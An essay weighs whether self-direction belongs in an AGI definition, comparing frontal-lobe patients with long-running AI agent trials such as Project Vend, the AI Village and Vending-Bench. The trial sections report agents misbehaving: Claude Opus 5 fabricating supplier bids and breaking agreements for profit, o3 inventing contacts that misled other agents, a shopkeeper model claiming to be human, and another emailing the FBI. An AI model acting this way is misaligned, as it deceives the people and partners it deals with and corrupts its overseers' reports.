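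The tests do not require autonomous operation. An engineer could restart the system before every item without lowering its score, as long as its stored memories survived. No item checks whether the system can recover from a crash or notice that it is about to run out of money for computing.

Judging by the published examples, a system that never starts anything on its own and sits idle between tests could score 100%. A tester begins every item by presenting a question, a recording or a task, and no item covers what the system does when nobody presents anything. Such a system would still be more than what people now think of as a chatbot, since it would follow live sound and video and remember last week's conversations.

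This is a problem for the list of tests, but not necessarily for the sentence that defines AGI. Someone can accept that sentence and still argue that the ten abilities don't fully capture it. Hendrycks and colleagues say their conception of intelligence is not exhaustive, although the omission they mention is bodily skill.

### A separate name for self-sustaining systems

One reply is that the paper deals with independence under other names. Hendrycks and colleagues define seven kinds of AI that matter strategically, and say that the others may arrive before or after AGI. Besides AGI, Self-Sustaining AI and Replacement AI, the list contains:

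- Pandemic AI, which can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic
- Cyberwarfare AI, which can design and execute multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy grids
- Recursive AI, which can carry out the whole of AI research and development, and create markedly more advanced systems, without human input
- Superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains

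Several of these definitions require a system to carry out a task, or to do so without people, but the definition of AGI requires neither. A Cyberwarfare AI must execute its campaign, while a system can earn the AGI definition's point for planning with a written plan. This looks like a deliberate choice to separate mental ability from independence, which makes sense because either can exist without the other.

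The reply works well against the demand for autonomous operation, because no adult operates indefinitely without other people and requiring this of AGI would set a standard above the human one. But the concept of Self-Sustaining AI doesn't address the rest of the objection well. Suppose a system managed a warehouse for a year, decided each day what needed doing, and let its owners switch it off whenever they liked. It would have the self-direction that the newsletter reader wanted, but it would not be a Self-Sustaining AI, because it wouldn't acquire resources or defend its existence. A system might also defend its existence only because its designers had ordered it to, and so without self-direction. Hendrycks and colleagues name one extreme form of independence, but they leave open whether the ordinary ability to manage one's own actions is part of an adult's cognitive proficiency.

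### Ability and habit

Psychologists distinguish maximal performance, what people can do when asked to do their best, from typical performance, what they do unasked in ordinary life. Intelligence tests measure maximal performance, and so do most items on the list. For example, testers ask for as many uses of a pencil as possible in one minute, or for the larger of two numbers as quickly as possible.

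A defender of the AGI Score can argue that a system's passivity shouldn't count against it. A gifted mathematician who watches television all day is still gifted, and no psychologist would lower her score on a reasoning test because of how she spends her time. The word "can" in the definition supports this argument, since a system that waits for instructions may be able to do anything once it has them.

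This is convincing as far as inclination goes. A system shouldn't lose points just because it does nothing when nobody wants anything. But managing one's own actions is also a skill, and people who try equally hard can differ in it. If two people are each asked to look after a shop for a week and do their best, with no further instructions, one might notice that the refrigerator is failing, deal with it before rearranging the window display, and leave the display alone once it is good enough. The other might try just as hard and miss the refrigerator. The week in the shop tests what they can do, just as the question about pencils does, except that the tester hasn't broken the work into tasks beforehand. The list doesn't include a test of this kind, though one would be compatible with everything else on it.

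Hendrycks and colleagues also make at least one exception to the focus on maximal performance. The test of personalization adherence measures what the system does without a reminder, so a tester who said "remember the Oxford comma" would ruin it. If following a preference without a reminder counts as an ability, noticing that a shop's refrigerator has failed could count as one too.

The story about Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why the difference matters to users. If the model could tell that the change was a bad idea, it would have earned full marks from a tester who asked for its judgement, but that judgement was useless to a programmer who didn't think to ask.

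### Timers and loops

Another reply is that passivity is easy to fix with ordinary software. A scaffold, the software around a model, can send it a prompt, carry out the action the model selects, add the result to what the model sees, and prompt it again. A timer can start this loop every morning. The same model in a chat window does nothing until a user writes, because the company designed the product that way. On this view, the model's passivity reflects a product decision and doesn't show a limit on its mind. Companies have good reasons for that decision, since many customers wouldn't want an assistant that spent their money or wrote to their colleagues unasked.

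The reply is right that a system can need a trigger and still direct itself. Alarm clocks, hunger and phone calls all prompt people to act, and we still regard those people as directing themselves if they decide what to do next. But a trigger can come with anything from no instructions to a complete list of them, so it helps to ask separately what starts the system, who chooses the work and who decides when to stop.

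| Arrangement | What starts it | Who chooses the work | Who decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering a question | The user's message | The user | The model, at the end of its answer |
| Fixed daily routine | A timer | The programmer | The programmer |
| Agent with an assigned goal | A person, then a loop | A person sets the goal, the model picks the steps | The model, or a limit on steps or spending |
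| Agent with an open brief | A timer | The model, within the brief | The model |

A fixed routine and an agent with an open brief both start work without a person prompting them, and a customer might find them equally active. Only the agent chooses its work, and it does so within a brief that someone else wrote. Human employees are in much the same position, so this needn't count against the agent.

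To test whether a model is passive only because of how it is deployed, a tester can give it an open brief and a recurring prompt with as little content as possible. If the message each morning contains only the time, the programmer has not helped choose that day's work. If the model then does sensible things, and finds new ones when circumstances change, it was passive only because of how it was deployed. If it repeats yesterday's work or invents pointless tasks, it lacks something that a timer can't supply. Trials in which models run shops and other long projects provide some evidence about which of these happens.

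Stopping is in some ways a harder test than starting. A loop makes starting trivial because the software prompts the model for another action after every step, but it also makes stopping difficult because the prompts continue after the model has finished. Scaffolds often limit steps or spending for this reason, and if the limit ends the work, the person who set it made the decision. A system that declares a job finished at the right moment, well before reaching the limit, has given better evidence of self-direction than one that merely started on time.

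It is less clear whether a scaffold may count towards the AGI Score. Hendrycks and colleagues forbid external tools in many tests, including those for arithmetic and memory storage, but allow a search engine for questions about current affairs. They set no rule for timers or loops. The essay *a bad definition of agi* argues that they have no principled way of deciding what to allow. One of its examples is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This arguably uses a strength in writing to cover for a weakness in logic, yet GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that could use it. The essay also describes a hypothetical AI modelled on the aliens in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, who think in packs. Each of the AI's four parts is stupid alone, but together they think much as a person does. Anyone who tested it with some of the parts switched off would wrongly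 conclude that it wasn't intelligent.

The example is a good argument against banning every added part, but it doesn't justify allowing them all. A workable rule is to exclude any support that supplies what the test is meant to measure. A test of whether a system can choose its own work would then allow a timer that shows only the time, but not a checklist that an engineer rewrites every morning. A test of whether the system can restart itself would exclude the same timer.

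Results also depend on the evaluator's scaffold. Kapoor says that models could not previously be compared directly on many of the benchmarks in his group's project, because earlier evaluators had run the models on different scaffolds. For a claim about self-direction, the most important part of the scaffold to publish is the exact text of the recurring prompt, because a single sentence such as "check the stock and reorder anything that is low" tells the model what to work on.

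## People who test well but cannot direct themselves

The newsletter reader compared a passive AI to an adult with an intellectual or developmental disability. Clinicians use the term "intellectual disability" more narrowly than this. *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence* gives three criteria for the diagnosis:

1. Significant limitations in intellectual functioning
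2. Significant limitations in adaptive behaviour, the conceptual, social and practical skills that people use to meet the demands of everyday life
3. Onset during the developmental period, meaning childhood or adolescence

Clinicians assess intellectual functioning with an IQ test and their own assessment of the person. Adaptive behaviour is how a person typically functions, which nobody can observe in an hour of testing, so clinicians usually ask someone who knows the person well. On the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, for example, a parent or carer reports whether the person usually, sometimes or never does certain everyday things, and a skill earns full marks only if the person does it without help or reminders. The clinician compares the result with those of people the same age. As with IQ, the average is 100, and a score of about 70 or below usually counts as a significant limitation.

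An adult who did well on an IQ test but never did anything unasked would probably score very badly on such a scale. But they would not have an intellectual disability, because they would not meet the first criterion. If the problem began with an injury at 40, they would not meet the third either. "Developmental disability" fits the reader's example better because it is a wider category that can include people of average or high intelligence, such as some autistic people. For the same reason, it doesn't imply low intelligence.

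Psychiatrists count some self-management as intellectual. The American Psychiatric Association's list of intellectual functions includes planning, judgement and learning from experience, according to *Evidence of validity and reliability of the adaptive functioning scale*. But psychiatrists grade the severity of an intellectual disability by adaptive functioning, or how well a person manages everyday life, according to *Oral language interventions can improve language outcomes in children with neurodevelopmental disorders*. They would have little need for this separate criterion if they could judge it from the person's intelligence. *Examining the Relationship between Adaptive Behavior and Intelligence* treats the two as distinct and says that clinicians cannot infer one from the other.

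A system that passes every ability test and then sits idle is therefore more like some people with brain injuries or brain disease than like people with intellectual disability.

### Loss of initiative

Abulia, from the Greek for "lack of will", is a neurological syndrome in which people rarely speak or act spontaneously. *Apathy Antedating and Evolving With Dementia* places it on a scale of severity between apathy at the mild end and akinetic mutism at the severe end. Patients with akinetic mutism are awake but hardly move or speak.

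*Case Report*, an article on catatonia in dementia, describes a man whose doctors thought he was in a coma after a brain haemorrhage. He lay still with his eyes shut and said nothing. Several days later, a junior doctor casually asked him to open his mouth and discovered he was awake and fully aware of his surroundings. The bleeding had destroyed the nerves he needed to open his eyes. He never tried to communicate, even to ask for help, but answered with gestures whenever someone prompted him.

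This is about as close as a human comes to a chatbot waiting for a message. It shows that awareness and understanding can survive when initiative is gone. However, answering with gestures is much less demanding than passing tests of mathematics or reasoning, so the case doesn't show that someone can lose all initiative and keep every other ability.

Abulia often affects thinking too. *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* lists mental slowness, poor attention and distractibility among the features of abulia. The article also reports that families of people with one form of frontotemporal dementia often complain that the patient "just sits around the house". The disease also damages other mental functions, so these patients' inactivity is poor evidence that initiative can fail on its own.

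Some clinicians treat a loss of motivation as separable from a loss of intelligence. The psychiatrist Robert Marin defined apathy as a loss of motivation that doesn't result from intellectual impairment, emotional distress or reduced consciousness, according to *Dysthymia and Apathy*. But a definition can't show how often people lose motivation without any of these causes. Patients who took a full set of tests provide stronger evidence.

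### The accountant who could not run his life

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR. He had been a successful accountant with a history of responsible behaviour until the age of 35, when surgeons removed a tumour from his brain. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that EVR then lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture, and eventually had to move in with his parents. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he also went through two divorces in two years and could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

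According to *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, EVR still had an IQ over 130, which puts him in roughly the top 2% of the population. He scored normal or better on almost all the standard tests of language, intelligence, attention and executive function that he took.

He started a business and a second marriage, so he wasn't passive. He had more trouble with the other parts of self-direction, choosing well among actions and stopping. An AI agent could likewise work constantly on the wrong things, and a test that checked only whether it started work unprompted would miss this.

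*The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* reviews research on patients like EVR, who do well in interviews and tests but have serious difficulties in everyday life. Some can describe a sensible way to do a task but then fail to do it, even though they understand the instructions and can make the necessary movements. Such a patient could earn the AGI Score's point for planning, which requires only a written plan.

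People with ventromedial damage often have trouble thinking through less structured problems, as well as acting on their conclusions. Schneider and Koenigs describe studies in which such patients had difficulty producing a workable plan for saving money and, in a simulated apartment search, took longer than healthy people but found fewer suitable options.

They also do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks to win or lose money. Two of the decks lose money in the long run. Healthy people gradually learn to avoid those decks, and begin to sweat slightly before drawing from them. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand. In a study of 344 people, poor results on the gambling task were associated mainly with ventromedial damage, while poor results on tests of executive function were associated with damage to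 other frontal areas. This suggests that the patients have lost a specific ability to judge what their options are worth, which most conventional tests don't measure.

Not everyone with severe frontal damage ends up like EVR. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* follows a man who had an object driven through his frontal lobe. Over eight years of testing, his intelligence, behaviour and working life remained largely normal, although tests of multitasking found difficulties that standard tests had missed. His injury affected only one side of the brain, which may be why he did better. Because doctors are more likely to publish striking cases, EVR's case shows that such an outcome is possible but not how common it is.

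### Simple errands with nobody giving instructions

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess studied three patients with traumatic injuries to the frontal part of the brain. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on a variety of other tests of frontal-lobe function. But all three had severe difficulty with two tests meant to capture the problems of everyday life. These tests were made up of fairly simple tasks and lasted 15 to 30 minutes.

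In the Six Element Test, people have to attempt six tasks within a time limit while following rules about the order. There isn't enough time to finish all six, so they have to decide for themselves when to switch tasks. The Multiple Errands Test takes place in a shopping area, where people have to buy items such as a brown loaf and find out several pieces of information while spending as little money as possible. The examiners record inefficient choices, broken rules, misunderstood instructions and tasks left undone.

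The patients typically spent too long on individual tasks. They could explain that they were supposed to switch between the six tasks but were less likely than healthy people to do so, according to *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression*. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed intentions normally but could not bring them back to mind after a delay unless something in the situation directly signalled them.

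If that is right, these patients have a problem with persistence rather than motivation. They could not remind themselves of the remaining tasks, but a scaffold would do this for a model if it listed those tasks after every step.

Three patients are too few to show how general the pattern is. In *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Tranel and colleagues (2007) gave closely adapted versions of both tests to 54 people. The errands took place in a shopping mall. The patients with brain damage had stable injuries, mostly from strokes or operations. The table shows each group's average results.

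| Group | People | Tasks attempted on the Six Element Test | Errors on the Multiple Errands Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | 9 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 8 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Damage elsewhere in the brain | 17 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| No brain damage | 20 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

The ventromedial patients made more than twice as many errors on the errands as healthy people did. That difference was statistically significant, as was the difference from patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The differences on the Six Element Test were not significant, so this study confirms only part of what Shallice and Burgess found.

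The same patients did as well as the other brain-damaged groups on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which the AGI Score uses for its adaptation item, and on the Trail Making Test, in which people join numbers and letters in alternating order. Every group's average was above the level psychologists regard as impaired, although some individuals fell below it. The study had so few patients that it could easily have missed small differences, but it supports the view that someone can pass a standard test of executive function and still handle a shopping trip badly.

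The researchers also checked whether, among the 34 brain-damaged people, those who did better on the ordinary tests did better on the two open-ended ones, the Six Element and Multiple Errands tests. IQ and memory scores showed no significant correlation with any result from either open-ended test. In a group this size, a correlation has to be above about 0.34 to be significant, so a weak relationship is still possible. Some card-sorting and Trail Making results did correlate with performance on the open-ended tests, mostly at between 0.4 and 0.6. A pass on the AGI Score's card-sorting item is therefore some evidence, though not strong evidence, that a person can manage open-ended work.

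Tranel and colleagues concluded that neither test was accurate enough to diagnose individual patients, and that the trip to the mall took a great deal of time and effort. Time and effort would be less of a problem in a similar test for AI, since a simulated mall can be run many times.

### Conscientiousness in healthy people

Healthy adults rarely have problems as severe as these, but they differ in how reliably they get things done. Psychologists measure this with questionnaires about conscientiousness, the personality trait of being responsible, reliable and hardworking.

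Conscientiousness has little to do with measured intelligence. *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* reports a correlation of −0.02 between conscientiousness and a number-series test, a common measure of fluid reasoning. According to *Non-Cognitive Predictors*, psychologists deliberately built the usual personality questionnaires to avoid overlap with intelligence tests, which may be part of the reason.

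There is weak evidence, though, that conscientiousness and intelligence are connected. In one experiment in *The relations between personality, components of executive functions, and intelligence*, more conscientious people did better on an intelligence test and switched between tasks more efficiently once the researchers controlled for four other personality traits. Without that adjustment, neither correlation was significant.

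Conscientiousness helps predict how well people do at school. Arthur Poropat combined studies of students from elementary school to university, with between 58,522 and 70,926 students for each personality trait. *The Role of Strategic Emotional Intelligence in Predicting Adolescents' Academic Achievement* reports his result for conscientiousness as a medium-sized effect of 0.46 standard deviations. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22, or roughly 5% of the differences in performance. *Academic Self-Concept Wins the Race* cites a later analysis that pooled earlier ones and found correlations of 0.22 with achievement tests and 0.28 with average grades. The paper describes the link between conscientiousness and academic performance as largely independent of intelligence.

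Another study that it cites found a larger gap, with conscientiousness correlating at 0.28 with school grades and 0.13 with standardised tests. This makes sense if conscientiousness mainly affects what people do over time. A grade usually reflects months of homework and deadlines, while a test takes place in one supervised sitting, and the AGI Score is much closer to a test.

Conscientiousness predicts success less well outside school. In *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*, the five main personality traits together had correlations of only about 0.20 to 0.23 with income and level of education, and conscientiousness alone had an average correlation below 0.10 with each. The article rejects the claim that personality generally predicts such outcomes better than IQ.

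These studies are also better evidence about persistence than about self-direction. A pupil can get excellent grades by steadily doing whatever the teacher assigns. The people being compared can also all get up in the morning and find something to do, so the studies can't show what would happen to someone who lost that capacity. Factor analysis misses abilities that nearly everyone shares for the same reason. Patients with brain damage are valuable evidence because they show what life is like without such an ability.

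### From patients to AI

The human evidence supports the newsletter reader on one important point, that someone can score very well on tests of ability and still be unable to manage their own life. It also weakens the possible reply that the definition can leave out self-direction for the same reason it leaves out motor skill. Patients who can move normally and understand their instructions still fail to do what they intended, so whatever they have lost is mental.

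It doesn't follow that self-direction is part of intelligence. One could say that EVR's intelligence was intact and he had lost something else, as his IQ of over 130 suggests. One could also say that he had lost a part of his intelligence that the tests didn't measure, which fits the patients' difficulties with the apartment search well. More tests would show exactly what such patients can and can't do, but people could agree on all the results and still disagree about which of those abilities to call intelligence.

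The evidence also doesn't show whether self-direction and ability can separate in the same way in AI systems. In these patients, damage to particular parts of the brain caused the separation, and we have no reason to assume that a language model has corresponding parts. Models have already departed from other human patterns. For example, they repeated nine digits more reliably than they reversed three.

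People and models also acquire their abilities differently. EVR became an accountant long before his operation, when he could still decide what to study and keep at it. His case shows that high ability can survive the loss of self-direction, but not that anyone could develop such ability without it. A language model learns from material that its developers select, so it might acquire broad knowledge and skill without ever having to direct itself. It might also pick up some self-direction, for example from training on long tasks. Researchers can find out only by testing the models themselves. A good starting point is Shallice and Burgess's method, in which the system would get several simple jobs, too little time to finish them all, and no signal telling it when to switch.

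## Testing whether an AI system can keep going on its own

The newsletter reader's two examples were Anthropic's vending stand experiment and the AI Village. In both, AI agents work toward a broad goal for weeks, far longer than any single task used to calculate the AGI Score takes.

### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* began in early 2025 with a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. For about a month, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the products, suppliers and prices, with instructions to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office messaging service. Staff at Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the shelves when the model asked. They also played the wholesalers, without telling the model.

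The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

The model also failed to stick to its own decisions. An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since staff made up 99% of the customers. The model agreed, announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, and was offering them again within days.

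At the end of March the model invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It then claimed to be a person and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It went back to normal after it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day and made up a meeting in which someone had explained the confusion as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or how the model recovered, so the recovery is poor evidence that the model could recover from another episode.

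The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and better tools. The model could now look up what each item had cost, keep customer records and set reminders for itself. The business opened branches in New York and London, and it mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making the model follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a request. But people wrote those procedures, so some of the improvement came from how the company managed the model.

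Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" because neither ended the conversation. Firmer instructions eventually solved this.

Anthropic says the agents still needed a lot of human support. People delivered the goods, and the shopkeeper had to check with a person before buying anything. People also got the agents out of trouble, for example by telling them that an onion contract they were about to sign was illegal under US law. Futurism reported that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test the system, the system started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before going broke.

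Andon Labs has since tried a full-sized shop, giving its agent Luna $100,000, a credit card and instructions to open a store in San Francisco and make a profit. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna chose the merchandise and interviewed about 20 applicants. It also wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

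For months Luna didn't raise the matter itself, though it made a sensible decision once someone asked. The question was leading, so it may have influenced the decision. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, another worker opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

The store was not yet profitable in September 2026. This is weak evidence about Luna's ability, because the rent alone is $7,500 a month and a human manager might have lost money too. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that a Stockholm café run by an agent also lost money at first because of rent and wages.

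### The AI Village

The AI Village is a project of AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do. It has run every weekday since 1 April 2025, according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*. Each AI agent has its own computer, internet access and access to a group chat. Every one to four weeks, staff assign a new goal, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a blog.

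Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the AI Village's first nine months, when 19 models worked on 16 goals that each took between 20 and 80 hours. The agents worked two hours a day at first and four by the end of the year. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a later stage, with 27 agents working eight hours a day. Running them around the clock is still an ambition, according to the AI Village newsletter. The project therefore tests persistence across many interrupted sessions but not autonomous operation.

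In the first few months, members of the public could advise the agents in the chat. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park. After staff closed the chat to outsiders, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment and won 98 subscribers for a blog. Tekofsky describes the later work as almost fully autonomous, although many of the customers and readers already followed the project. Staff still stepped in when agents seemed to give up or met technical problems they couldn't solve.

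A year after the first fundraiser, an agent posting as Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) announced that a new fundraiser had raised $115 from three supporters. The first fundraiser had human advisers, and the gap between the two amounts suggests how much its result depended on people. The gap doesn't show that the agents got worse, both because of that human help and because the $115 was a running total.

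The agents worked toward their goal for two weeks and ran an experiment with 39 participants, but it couldn't answer the question they had set out to study. According to a summary on the AI Digest timeline, they needed 126 responses and never set up the conditions they meant to compare. An AI model wrote that summary and it may contain errors, but Tekofsky confirms that the design had no control condition.

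The typical failures changed during 2025. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acted for two weeks as if it were trapped, when it was clicking in the wrong place, and published a plea for help. Tekofsky had not seen these problems in their successors, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. She found that agents at the end of the year stayed on task for longer but often became less effective once they had done the most obvious things.

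That last observation is the most useful for judging self-direction, because an agent has to choose its own work once the obvious jobs are finished. One goal was to carry out "acts of kindness", which left the choice almost completely open. The agents' efforts included thank-you emails to strangers, some of whom regarded them as spam. By day 433, according to the AI Digest timeline, agents were writing a crossword about the Village and turning each other's messages into poems. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, had published 44 numbered fragments of text and then stopped. The other agents decided that its silence was deliberate, but the timeline contains no evidence of this, and an outside observer couldn't tell whether it had chosen to stop or had broken down.

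Tekofsky calls these events existence proofs, meaning they show what can happen but not how often. The Village runs a single copy of each model, with one accumulated memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded so many software errors in its notes that it came to expect them, and nobody knows whether a fresh copy would have done the same. To estimate how often a model goes wrong, researchers would need to run it several times from the same starting point.

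### The vending machine as a benchmark

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a simulated business to test whether an AI agent can keep going on its own. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each job is simple, but it is hard to keep doing all of them. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

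Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the same job for five hours. The table shows some of their results.

| Who ran the machine | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 67, the end of the run |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
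| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Someone choosing a system to run a real business would care about both results. The human figure is weak because it comes from a single run, which can't show how much people vary.

Many of the failures began when the agent mistakenly tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived. A person would have waited or checked again later. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed, declared it closed, and wrote to the FBI to report the daily $2 fee as theft. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

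Recovery was possible but rare. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at about message 245. More than 800 messages later, it worked out from the date on an old email that its stock had arrived, and began selling again. An assessor would want to know that the model had recovered without help, but the final balance would hardly distinguish this run from one in which it struggled throughout.

The benchmark doesn't test whether a model starts work unasked, because the software told the model to continue its mission whenever it replied without using a tool. But one variation does bear on initiative. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, the model didn't sell more and tended to wait for the next day, over and over, as if the threat of bankruptcy had been keeping it working.

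The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs gives margins of about 7% and 19% for these averages.

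According to Andon Labs, the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. In the first version, every model on average stopped selling before the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result. But that estimate is a calculation that didn't require anyone to stay alert for a year. If the leading models do work steadily to the end, the remaining gap has more to do with finding good prices than with persistence.

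An agent can also raise its balance by being dishonest. In Andon Labs' tests, Claude Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, behaved better but earned less than its predecessors (Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026)). Its lower balance doesn't show that it was worse at sticking to a goal. Counting the days on which the agent kept the machine stocked and dealt with problems would be a better measure of persistence.

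### Whether persistence is only memory

If agents go off track because they run out of memory, a better memory would fix the problem and persistence would not need its own test. Backlund and Petersson's agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of their history. To check whether memory was the cause, they compared the day each model's history first reached this limit with the day its sales stopped.

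Across nine models, the day a model's context window filled up and the day it stopped selling had a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window was full, whereas Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Backlund and Petersson concluded that a full context window doesn't by itself explain the failures.

The correlation supports this conclusion only very weakly, because it is based on nine pairs of averages and one of them, Gemini 2.0 Pro's, is extreme. Without that pair, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that correlation wouldn't show that full memories cause failures, since the number of days it takes to fill the context window depends on how much a model writes each day.

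The timing also fits an explanation involving memory. Once the window is full, the agent can no longer see the oldest messages, so an agent that forgets something important would get into trouble some time afterwards. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory filled.

Two other findings are better evidence that memory isn't the whole problem. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger ones. That test covered only one model, with five runs at each size, so the logs are more convincing. An agent that misreads a delivery date still has the email and could check the storage room again in the afternoon. Instead, it draws the wrong conclusion from information it has and acts on it for weeks. A perfect record might make this worse by preserving the mistake.

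### Notebooks and learning

GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in 2025. Developers have since relied heavily on saved text to carry information from one session to the next. Chatbot products store facts about a user and add them to later prompts, and agents write notes in files they can reopen. Continual learning would instead adjust the model's weights as it gains experience, so that it no longer had to look the information up.

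The systems in this section's trials relied on saved text for memory. Anthropic, for instance, did not train a special model to be a shopkeeper in either phase of Project Vend. Hendrycks and colleagues forbid external tools when testing memory storage, so an assessor who follows them can't use these trials to give newer models a higher score on that ability. The trials are evidence of how much a system can do when it can save notes.

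If the claim is only that a system can run a shop for a month, the notebook should count, because taking notes is a normal part of the job. The person in the Vending-Bench trial wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers.

An AI system's notes help it remember only if it checks them at the right time. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries and never read them again, though writing them may have helped it reason. Luna had an attendance policy in its memory but didn't look for it until Andon Labs told it to. Like Shallice and Burgess's patients, Luna needed a reminder. An assessor has to know where reminders come from, because those the system sets for itself, as in the second phase of Project Vend, are part of its performance, while those from an engineer are outside help.

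Testers also need to check whether the system's notes are accurate. In the AI Village, o3 filled gaps in its data with invented entries and later forgot that it had invented them, so it carried false information from one day to the next. It once convinced the other agents that an invented list of 93 contacts was real, and they lost more than eight hours as a result. Testers can detect this problem by comparing the notes with the real history of the run, which is easy in a simulation that records everything.

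### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of AI agents' staying power comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time that skilled people typically need for the task. Most of the tasks involve software or research engineering. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as:

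chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a four-hour task and reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A model with a 16-hour horizon could therefore still fail one in five tasks that take a person an afternoon.

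The calculation for 99% is only an illustration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a reliable 99% figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Even the 80% figure isn't independent of the 50% one. Because only two numbers describe the whole curve, better results on very long tasks can make the 80% horizon shorter, as METR (2026) acknowledges.

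Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes in early 2025. In January 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at 320 minutes, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. METR (2026) had already said in January that it had few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do, and a test can't show how much further a model could go if the model succeeds at nearly everything in it.

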